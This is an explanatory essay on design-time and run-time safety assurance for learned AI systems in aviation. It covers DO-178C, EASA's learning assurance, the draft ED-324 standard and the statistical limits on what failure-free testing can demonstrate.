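# Design-time and run-time assurance for learned AI systems

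## How assurance works for software written to a specification

Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Regulators in fields like aviation and nuclear power ask for it before they allow a product into use, because failures can kill people. Their methods were developed for software that engineers write to a specification. An authority approves one exact version, and engineers re-examine the software whenever it changes. A growing number of systems, including large language models (programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it), instead get their behaviour from training on data. How far the older methods apply to these systems depends on what the methods assume, and those assumptions are easiest to see in a case where they hold.

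### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often present assurance as a safety case. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), adapt a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. They drop the adjectives "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from the wording they quote, because a document can be a safety case even if it is a bad one.

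A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the warning sounds before the aircraft reaches the selected altitude". Evidence is a known fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result, a log of hazards or a mathematical proof. The argument connects them by explaining why this evidence is enough for this claim. Holloway and Graydon call that explanation the warrant, a term from the study of reasoning. Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence. A case also needs context, which defines the terms and the conditions under which the claim applies, and it contains assumptions, statements that the case relies on without supporting them. For example, a case which concludes that the design has eliminated every identified hazard assumes that somebody identified all the credible ones.

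### One function, from requirement to approval

Makers of airborne software mostly work to DO-178C, a document that the American aviation standards body RTCA completed in 2011. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show that software complies with airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017), and the European regulator publishes matching guidance. DO-178C sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them and describes the evidence that would show they have been met. The amount of work required depends on the software's level, which ranges from A (most demanding) to E (no objectives) and is determined by the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft.

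An altitude alert is a simple enough example to follow from start to finish. *Altitude alerting system or device* (US Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) requires turbojet-powered civil aeroplanes to carry a device that warns the pilot, by sound and by light, in time to level off at a preselected altitude. Industry can choose the method. Older FAA guidance describes one airline's system, which gave the visual signal 1,000 feet before the selected altitude and the sound 500 feet before it. The example below uses those two figures, and its other details are invented.

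Before any programming, a separate system safety process considers what could go wrong (no tone, a tone at the wrong height, a false tone) and hands the software team a set of requirements and a software level. The team refines these into high-level requirements for the software. One of them reads: when the altitude data are valid and the aircraft is within 500 feet of the selected altitude, sound the tone once. Reviewers check that this sentence complies with the system requirement above it and that it is accurate, consistent and unambiguous, and they record a link, or trace, between the two. The team also develops a software architecture, which divides the program into parts, and from Level C upwards it writes more detailed, low-level requirements as well. A programmer then writes the line

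`if (valid && !sounded && gap <= 500) soundTone();`

where `gap` is the distance in feet to the selected altitude and `sounded` records whether the tone has already gone off for that altitude. Another trace links the line to its requirement.

Testers derive their tests and the expected results from the requirement, not from the code. The tone should sound at 500 feet but not at 501. It should also stay silent at 500 feet if the data is invalid or the tone has already sounded. Testers add robustness tests with abnormal inputs, such as an impossible altitude reading, and run tests on the type of computer the aircraft will carry.

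An analyst then checks which parts of the code those tests never exercised. Holloway explains in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that the coverage the standard requires depends on the software's level. Level D needs no such analysis. Level C needs every statement to run at least once, and for this line the single test that sounds the tone is enough. Level B also needs the decision to be true in one test and false in another, so two tests are enough. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false, but the four tests in the previous paragraph are enough. One has all three conditions true, and each of the others has a different condition false and the rest true.

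Holloway insists that this analysis is a check on the tests, not a test itself. It also exposes code that nobody asked for. If a programmer had left in a line that mutes the tone during bench trials, no requirement would mention it, so no test would trigger it, and the analysis would show that the line never ran.

For approval, the maker submits a defined set of records to the FAA and keeps the rest available on request. The approval covers a baseline, meaning the exact, recorded version of everything in it. The FAA also wants to be sure that the aircraft carries that version, so if the software can be loaded in the field, a mechanic must be able to verify the part number of the loaded copy, and the equipment must guard against corruption, partial loading and accidental activation of the loading function in flight.

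DO-178C does not present this reasoning as a safety case, so Holloway and Graydon reconstructed one. At Level D, the lowest level with objectives, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It rests on two others, that the high-level requirements correctly refine the system requirements and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. A second argument, about confidence, covers the quality of planning, verification, configuration management (control of versions and records), quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

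The reconstruction showed that, for many steps, neither DO-178C nor its supporting documents explain why the listed evidence is sufficient, and the warrant is only an assertion that it is. The safety record provides better support. In 2012, after about two decades of the previous edition, Holloway reported that no fatal commercial accident had been attributed to a software error. But that record stops in 2012 and covers the practice as a whole. It doesn't show which parts of the practice were responsible, so it is hard to judge what a maker could safely leave out or replace.

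### Changing one line

Suppose pilots report that the tone comes too late in a fast climb. At 3,000 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs 500 feet in ten seconds. The maker changes 500 to 600 in the line above, and the tone comes two seconds earlier.

Before releasing a changed version, the maker has to carry out a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and what the maker must verify again. Under the procedure in the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), the analyst identifies the released baseline that the new version starts from, the problem reports it addresses and any new functions. The analyst then checks for effects on the software level, the development and verification environment, the processes, the tools, the hardware, the configuration data, the interfaces, and the requirements, design and code. The check of requirements, design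 and code has to include parts that nobody edited but that the change affects.

The alert's traces lead up to a requirement that still contains the figure 500 and to the system requirement above it, and down to the tests. Suppose a separate routine turns the cockpit radio down at 500 feet so that the pilot can hear the tone. That routine hasn't changed, but the tone now starts while the radio is still loud.

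| Evidence from the first approval | After the change |
|---|---|
| Review of the tone requirement | Repeat, because its figure has changed |
| Tests at 500 and 501 feet | Replace with tests at 600 and 601 feet |
| Tests with invalid data and with the tone already given | Run again, because the edited line decides the outcome |
| Tests of the radio routine | Redo, because its timing relative to the tone has changed |
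| Tests of the visual signal at 1,000 feet | Keep, if the analysis finds no shared data or timing |
| Records on the test tools | Keep, because the tools are the same |
| Version records and part number | Issue anew |

ARP4754B, a newer guideline for whole aircraft systems, makes the sorting explicit. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the analyst labels each element as new, modified, affected, or both unmodified and unaffected, and that label determines the assurance work.

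The "keep" rows make maintenance affordable because old evidence remains valid wherever the analyst can show that the change does not affect it. When a maker installs the same software unchanged in another aircraft, the FAA lets the maker reuse the original approval if the software level is high enough for the new use and the service history is acceptable.

### What the method takes for granted

All of this depends on someone having written down the required behaviour. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* uses the term "actionable specification" for requirements precise enough to check against. In his notation, ψ describes the starting conditions and φ describes what must be true at the end. A system S is correct if, whenever it runs from a state where ψ holds, it finishes in a state where φ holds. For the alert, ψ might be "valid data, a gap of 500 feet,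 no tone so far" and φ might be "the tone has sounded". Testers need φ to decide whether a result is a pass or a fail.

The written requirements must also be complete. DO-178C can treat correct software as safe only because a separate process has already supplied every requirement needed for safety. Holloway notes that correctness does not generally imply safety. For example, an alert may sound at 500 feet, as required, but still be too late to help.

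The method also assumes that each part of the software traces to a requirement. Coverage analysts need these links to identify unwanted code, and impact analysts use them to find the tests for an edited line. Another assumption is that the approved version stays fixed, because test results apply only to the version tested.

The remaining assumption is that engineers can localise the effects of a change, and they work hard to make this true. Goodloe describes conservative programming rules that forbid recursion and allocating memory while the program runs. These rules restrict the designer but keep the analysis tractable. The FAA asks for separate analyses of how components depend on each other's data and how they control each other's execution, and points out that both rely on a design that specifies those dependencies. These analyses should find connections like the radio routine.

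### How training produces behaviour

Suppose the maker replaced the line of code with a trained model. Engineers would first collect data, perhaps recordings of thousands of climbs and descents in which pilots had marked the moment when a tone would have helped. The model itself is a large formula, usually a neural network, whose output depends on its input and on a set of numbers called weights. Training begins with arbitrary weights. A program feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs lie from the pilots' marks, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

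new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error rises with that weight)

Training repeats this adjustment many times over the data. The engineers choose settings such as the step size and the number of layers, but not the individual weights. After training, they test the model on examples they held back, because they want it to answer correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, usually on far less data, making the same kind of adjustment to the existing weights.

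A learned system gets its behaviour from training and keeps its weights fixed in use, while a learning system's weights keep changing as it operates. Which kind a system is depends on what the maker releases, not on the training technique. Goodloe describes reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, as learning during deployment, but a developer can also run it in a simulator, freeze the weights and ship a learned system. A maker who retrains a model every month and releases each result separately has a series of learned systems, each with its own baseline.

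A trained system can still have a written specification. A tester could check a trained alert against the sentence about 500 feet, and Goodloe gives aircraft collision avoidance as another function that engineers know how to specify. Nobody knows how to write an equivalent sentence for recognising a hummingbird in a photograph, so examples have to serve as the specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a specification made of examples is always incomplete, since no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the model behaving smoothly between its training examples.

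Even with a good specification, it is doubtful that requirements can be traced to parts of a learned system, because training leaves no record of which weights serve which requirement. The system has a fixed version only if it has stopped learning. The effects of a change may not be localised either, since fine-tuning can alter every weight and a single weight may contribute to many outputs. A developer who fine-tunes the alert for fast climbs therefore has no list of the behaviours that stay the same, and has to measure whether other behaviours have changed. Aviation bodies have begun to adapt their development process to data and training with problems like these in mind.

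### Design time and run time

Design time is everything that happens before the maker releases a version, including specification, training, testing and approval. Run time is when the system operates and its outputs have effects. Almost all the evidence for the altitude alert comes from design time. But even for conventional software, the FAA recommends that makers of Level A and B software consider protection mechanisms that act while the program runs, because static analysis or probabilistic reasoning alone may not be adequate.

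More remains uncertain at release when a system has learned components. The National Academies give the example of a detector that flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. Testers can estimate its error rate only by assuming that the unfamiliar inputs they tried resemble those it will meet in use, and they cannot check that assumption before deployment. The National Academies also expect systems in open surroundings, such as public roads, to need repeated data collection and retraining as they encounter new situations. The maker would then change the system routinely and would have to keep the safety case up to date while the system is in service.

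Assurance therefore has to establish whether each piece of design-time evidence still holds at run time, and whether it still holds after the system changes. The evidence that the alert stays silent at 501 feet holds at run time as long as the aircraft carries the same code and the same type of computer, and an impact analysis determines whether it holds after a change. Neither question has as short an answer for a trained model's score on held-back examples.

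## Extending the development process to data and training

Aviation regulators and manufacturers have mostly responded to these difficulties by keeping their existing process, with its levels, reviews and fixed baseline, and adding steps for data and training. There is a good case for this, because once a trained model's weights stop changing, it is a piece of software that engineers can record, test and protect from alteration. Safety engineers can also work out what harm its failures could do without knowing how it was built. The process needs replacing only in the middle, where people refine requirements into code and then check the code against them.

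### Requirements, traces and coverage

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe how that middle part breaks down. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, and want regulators to agree on one way to approve such systems.

The trouble starts with the requirements. In supervised learning, each training example comes with its right answer. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, write the training set as

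T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ)

where each x is an input and each y is the answer that an unknown function f gives for it. Training looks for a function h that approximates f. For the trained altitude alert, x holds the flight data at one moment, y records whether the pilots wanted a tone then, and f is the judgement the pilots were using. So f does the job of a requirement, but nobody has written it down. Reviewers can't check it for ambiguity, and engineers know its value only at the n points in their data.

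Traceability also fails, because even a small network may hold thousands of weights, and none of them matches a figure in a requirement the way the handwritten alert's 500 did. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits how well anyone can link a requirement to its implementation.

Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it is no longer useful. For every input, a typical network's program multiplies the values by weights, adds the results and passes them to the next layer. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test can therefore bring coverage to 100%. An untrained network with arbitrary weights would get the same score. Coverage analysis could expose a leftover line that muted the tone in the handwritten alert, but if a network had learned to stay silent at some rare combination of speed and altitude, there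 would be no unexecuted line to reveal the fault.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE examined these gaps in a joint statement of concerns. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) outlines what a new standard would have to provide. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the two bodies concluded in the statement that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. That conclusion would allow developers to keep those methods and add to them.

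### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed the main addition, which it named learning assurance. In a paper quoted in Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency argued for shifting assurance towards the data, which should be correct, complete and representative, and towards the learning and its verification. EASA later defined learning assurance as all the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The model must also generalise to inputs that were not used in training and be robust to disturbances such as noise.

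| Conventional evidence | Problem with a trained model | Evidence under learning assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements refined step by step into code | The behaviour comes from examples | Performance requirements for the learned part and quality requirements for its data |
| A trace from each line of code to a requirement | Individual weights match no requirement | A record that runs from the raw data through training to the released model |
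| Structural coverage of the code | One test can reach 100% | Checks that the data cover the operating conditions, and tests on independent data |
| Tests of the program on the aircraft's type of computer | Training happens on different machines | A demonstration that the installed model performs like the trained one |

These substitutes only partly replace the originals. An investigator can use the record of data and training to find which recordings and settings produced a faulty version, but not which weights cause the fault. After retraining, the maker can't use the record to determine which old test results still hold, whereas it could use the traces to do this when the 500 became 600.

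EASA also asks for explainability, partly to make up for this. Developers and auditors need to understand the model well enough to justify its behaviour and find faults, for example by using heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a result. Pilots need explanations they can use in flight. Where developers can't fully understand the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track their decision-making.

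### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs up from tests of small parts to tests of the whole. EASA's guidance adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. SAE and EUROCAE use the same shape in their joint draft standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The trained altitude alert, again with invented details, illustrates how the steps fit together.

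The maker begins with the conventional hazard assessment and software level, then separates the learned part from everything around it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE on a draft of the standard, defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure this package as a single unit. In the alert, ordinary code can still check that the data are valid and that the tone hasn't already sounded. The model decides only when to give the signal, so the constituent is the model and the code that prepares its inputs.

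The constituent now gets requirements of its own. One might require it to give the signal 8 to 15 seconds before the aircraft reaches the selected altitude, in at least 99.9% of cases, during climbs and descents of 500 to 6,000 feet a minute below 45,000 feet. Testers can check this, unlike a requirement to give the signal "when a tone would help". A programmer could meet the requirement without a network, but the example makes the steps easy to follow. The limits on vertical speed and altitude belong to the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

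Defining that domain takes judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a procedure for doing so and applies it to PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. The resulting domain was more detailed than others that engineers had defined for the same use. That is a sign of progress, but it also means that competent teams can describe the same function's operating conditions at quite different levels of detail. Everything later in the process relies on that description.

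The next step is data management, in which developers set quality requirements such as completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set, which helps them choose between candidate models, and a test set, which they hold back until the end. To check completeness for the alert, they could split vertical speed into 11 bands, altitude into nine and direction into two, which gives 198 combinations, and count the recordings in each. If no recordings cover fast descents from above 40,000 feet, they must collect some or narrow the operational design domain.

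Such a grid is practical for three quantities but not for camera images, since a single high-definition video frame contains over six million values, as Paterson and colleagues point out. Developers of a vision system instead have to decide which features of the world matter, such as weather or the angle of the sun, and check that the data covers those. If they overlook a feature, the data can pass the completeness check and still lack important cases.

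Developers then choose the model's design and train it, documenting the tools and settings so that the delivered model can be traced to a known dataset and training run. If they want to use the training software as evidence of safety, they need to qualify that software separately. EASA prefers developers to rely on the training software as little as possible and to focus their evidence on the frozen model that goes into the aircraft.

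Testers then verify the model by measuring its performance on independent data that reflect operational conditions. They also try small disturbances, such as a few feet of error in the altitude reading, to see whether the signal shifts too much. EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the ones developers had. The agency funded a research project, MLEAP, partly to find practical ways to produce these bounds.

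In the last step, developers put the model into the aircraft. They often train it on powerful computers with software that is unsuitable for avionics, then convert it to run on a much less powerful machine. The conversion may round each weight to fewer digits, and thousands of small rounding errors could together move the signal by a second. The maker must document the conversion and show that it hasn't degraded the model's behaviour.

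From here the existing software and hardware standards apply unchanged. Programmers again have an exact list of operations and numbers to implement, and ordinary methods can show that each software item meets its own requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that item-level checks can't establish that the installed model matches the trained one, so the maker has to assess that after integration. If the computer or development environment later changes, the maker needs to do an impact analysis to decide which objectives must be met again.

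### York's safety-case method

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method that covers similar activities. Developers set the scope of the safety claims, translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned component, and then assure the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. They may have to return to another stage because of what they find. For example, if the model violates a requirement under some conditions during verification, they may need a stricter requirement and more data. Bezzecchi and colleagues list AMLAS among the sources that the working group behind ED-324 considered.

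AMLAS differs most in that it produces a safety case for the component. Each stage comes with argument patterns, which are partly completed arguments in a standard diagram notation. Developers fill in the details of their system and attach their evidence. DO-178C leaves many of its reasons unstated, as Holloway and Graydon found when they reconstructed them, but a developer who follows AMLAS has to write down why a particular dataset or test is good enough, and a reviewer can challenge the explanation. Using a pattern doesn't make the explanation true, though, and Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong place can be dangerous.

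York's researchers also separate safety from performance. They use the example of a component that detects road signs for a self-driving car. It could miss a stop sign, mistake a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph one, or apply an exit-lane sign to the main carriageway of a motorway and stop the car in fast traffic. An overall accuracy score counts each of these as one error, although their consequences depend on the vehicle and the road. SAE and EUROCAE, in their slides, instead call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is defensible only if safety engineers set a separate threshold for each dangerous kind of error. A 99.9% requirement for the trained alert would be a poor one if the remaining 0.1% were all fast climbs.

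### The price of extending the process

The draft standard's first issue covers only supervised models that developers train offline and freeze before use, and only up to Level C. If the hazard assessment calls for Level A or B, the two most demanding levels, the maker cannot use the standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the working group has not agreed on initial guidance for those levels. EASA has taken the same position for its first approvals. A maker also cannot argue for a lower level on the grounds that the learned part is a small piece of a larger system.

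Each restriction preserves something the older process depends on. Supervised learning supplies expected answers, so testers can still tell a pass from a fail. A reinforcement learner gets rewards, and a high total reward doesn't show that any particular action was right. Freezing the weights preserves the approved baseline. In Halldale's article, EASA says makers would update such a system by retraining it offline and introducing the new version through a controlled, documented change, while monitoring the system in service for deviations. (Makers of medical devices can get some planned updates approved in advance.) The ceiling at Level C limits the harm if the new evidence is weaker than believed.

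The last restriction, the ceiling on assurance levels, reflects doubt about the method itself. If regulators and industry thought learning assurance gave as much confidence as conventional assurance, they would have less reason to exclude the levels where confidence matters most. Offline training and frozen weights, by contrast, are engineering choices that many useful systems can work within.

The standard is also late. In August 2025 the working group was dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026 the group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish supporting information and a report on use cases in June 2027, along with a study of what reinforcement learning would require. Makers may therefore have the objectives some months before the group's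 worked examples of how to meet them.

EASA's rules are at a similar stage. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal is general, and a second is meant to connect it to the rules for individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second was due in 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments on the first had closed in March, but that EASA had not yet published its responses or issued the second proposal. Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported that EASA was worried the standard would arrive too late to support this rulemaking. For now, the agency handles applications individually, through special conditions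 and similar documents.

Meanwhile, EASA's technical guidance is moving beyond the draft standard. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI for comment in June 2026, and the consultation closed in August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that work with explicit rules and symbols) and "advanced automation", in which the person responsible may be elsewhere or absent during the operation. These additions widen the range of systems that regulators are prepared to examine, but a concept paper does not amount to approval.

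### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level function

The FAA, by contrast, prefers to learn from particular applications before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient. A small tool to assist pilots, made by the avionics company Collins Aerospace, was an early test of this approach.

The aid, Recommended Cruise Level, suggests an optimal altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA classified it at Level D because it only gives advice, which the pilot can choose whether to follow. A speaker who described the project in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* said, "We started small." Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence without exposing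 flights to much danger.

Collins submitted a white paper that described the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain. It explained how the company collected and prepared the training data and trained the network, including the tools and settings it used. It also reported test results as evidence that the trained model met its accuracy and reliability requirements and performed its advisory function.

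The two sides then used the FAA's issue paper process, in which the agency and an applicant work out how to show compliance when a design raises a question that existing guidance doesn't settle. They agreed on how the new evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA recorded this in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The network still had to meet the usual requirements, even though it was only one component of the software. An agreement of this kind establishes what the applicant must show, but it is not itself approval of a product.

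The project shows that the FAA will accept evidence about data and training for a real function. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, go further and treat it as proof that existing processes can accommodate machine learning, but the function avoided the hardest problems. Its Level D classification removed two of the objectives that neural networks have most trouble meeting, those for structural coverage and low-level requirements. Its outputs are also unusually easy to check, because a slower algorithm already does the same job. Testers can in principle run that algorithm on as many inputs as they like and compare the results, which they couldn't do for a task like recognising a runway through fog, where no such algorithm exists.

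### The FAA's objection to the draft standard

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA is unhappy with the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model, and would like more attention to the finished model that goes into the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- precision, or how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data
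- behaviour, both inside the operational design domain, where the FAA calls it intended, and outside, where it calls it unintended
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence, a statistical measure of how good the output is
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- completeness of the data across all valid inputs

The worry behind this is reasonable, because a team can document its data, follow every step of the W and still train a bad model. Conventional software has the same problem in principle, and the FAA accepts DO-178C even though much of its evidence concerns planning, reviews and records. But software developed under DO-178C has a long safety record, which learning assurance lacks. At the event where the Collins project came up, the same speaker argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its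 effect on the system's safety, regardless of how they implemented it.

Parts of the slides that SAE International and EUROCAE presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025 amount to a reply to the objection, though the slides don't address it directly. Under the draft, engineers set system-level requirements for performance and data quality as well as for the process, and the potential effect of a failure determines how much evidence they need. SAE and EUROCAE describe a deployed model as simply software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The process controls are meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour while the technology is new.

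If a model's requirement tolerates some wrong answers, calling the model "correct" can only mean that it met its thresholds in testing. The reply therefore depends on how strong those tests are, and the FAA is right to ask about them. EASA (2026) gives a better defence of process evidence in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, arguing that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it.

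Suppose the trained alert scores 99.9% on 10,000 test recordings. If many of those recordings came from the same flights as the training data, the score overstates how well the alert will do on new flights. Someone with only the finished model and its score can't discover this. They also need records of where the recordings came from and how the team divided them between training and testing. Assessing two of the FAA's characteristics, expected error and completeness of the data, depends on such records.

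The dispute is therefore mostly about which evidence should support the main claim. The FAA has the stronger argument for relying mainly on evaluation of the trained model, because that model is what runs on the aircraft. But an evaluation would prove much less than it seemed to without a trustworthy history of the data. If the two regulators adopt different requirements, manufacturers will have to do much of the work twice, which Bezzecchi and colleagues fear could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft.

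### Functions that nobody can bound

Every part of the W-shaped process relies on a statement of what the learned component should do and under which conditions. Developers need it to decide which data are representative, and testers need it to recognise a wrong answer. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model released without one fixed task, has no such statement. Suppose an airline let pilots ask such a model anything during a flight. Nobody could list the valid inputs, so testers couldn't tell which questions were missing from the test set. Many questions would also have no single expected answer to compare the model's output with.

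Evaluating the finished model, as the FAA prefers, doesn't avoid this difficulty. Measuring precision requires an expected output, and the agency's distinction between intended and unintended behaviour requires defined limits on the operating conditions. York's researchers say AMLAS is mainly for traditional components such as image classifiers, not for generative models such as large language models. EASA acknowledges a milder form of the difficulty even for the systems it already covers, since engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from system to component.

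The first steps of the W make sense again if the maker narrows the language model's use. Suppose it uses the model only to sort mechanics' written fault reports into 40 categories. The task is bounded, experienced mechanics can label examples, and testers can count errors and assess which ones are dangerous. The record of data and training is still missing, though, if the maker bought the model from a company that doesn't disclose its training data. The maker can document its own test set and the exact version it installed, but it can't trace that version back to raw data as EASA's guidance expects.

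People could also check every result. For AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the organisation relies on unverified outputs, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A mechanic who reads each report and confirms its category could therefore use a model whose training nobody outside its developer has examined. This works where checking takes little effort and there is time to do it. A pilot with ten seconds before reaching the selected altitude can't check the alert's reasoning first, so that kind of use requires good enough evidence about the model before takeoff.

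## What tests and proofs before release can establish

Most of the evidence about a trained model comes from testing it. Under ideal conditions, testers can calculate how much evidence a set of tests with no failures provides, which is often less than people expect.

### The limit from failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same probability p, and one result has no influence on the next. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, testers can work out how large p would have to be for such a run to have only a 5% chance:

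(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 give about 0.1%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. If one of n trials fails, the upper limit is about 4.7/n.

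The trials also have to be representative, which means that testers draw them from the mix of situations the system will meet in use.

Civil aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. Showing by testing alone that one of these systems meets the target would take far too long. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a maker would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

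Testing a language model takes far less time per trial, but the model also faces far more trials in use. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 representative prompts and finds no harmful answer. The upper limit on the failure rate is then three in 100,000. If users send a billion prompts a day, the test result is consistent with anything from zero to 30,000 failures a day.

The developer would need to run 3 billion prompts without finding a failure, equal to three days of that traffic, to bring the limit down to one failure a day. A large company could run that many. Judging the answers is harder, since one person spending a minute on each would need about 5,700 years. The developer could use another model to judge them, but if it catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

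### Ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 established that this difficulty cannot easily be avoided. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered an even stricter target than the one above, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

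Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether engineers could test for a shorter time, fix each fault they found and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. The target was fewer than three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

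Butler and Finelli found one favourable case, a system that receives an input only once a month. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its makers can't shorten testing this way. Language models are closer to the favourable case because a developer can run many conversations in parallel, but still has to judge the results.

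Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. For an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, they derived the chance that a system which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. An assessor who wants 95% confidence can rely on the formula for only the next 53 hours.

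A good development process doesn't provide the missing confidence either. If a method has produced n successful systems and no failures, the same kind of reasoning gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the chance that the next one succeeds. After ten successes that is 92%, which is far too low for a system that could bring down an aircraft.

Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their message was still valid, but objected to two common readings of it. They had shown only how the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the available evidence, and some people had taken this to be a fixed numerical limit. Others had used the argument to defend aviation's practice of approving software without demonstrating its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that if nobody can demonstrate that software meets a requirement, regulators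 should say so and decide openly what risk to accept. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. Confidence in the results of such tests depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the "oracle", the means of telling a right result from a wrong one, such as the automated judge of 3 billion answers.

### Using evidence from before the tests

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why engineers do not test aircraft software for 342,000 years. The rest of the assurance process already gives them reasons to think that the software has no dangerous faults, so testing only has to add to a strong belief.

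Conservative Bayesian inference turns this into a calculation. An ordinary Bayesian assessor has to state a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can fully justify. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds which complete set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs makes the system look worst.

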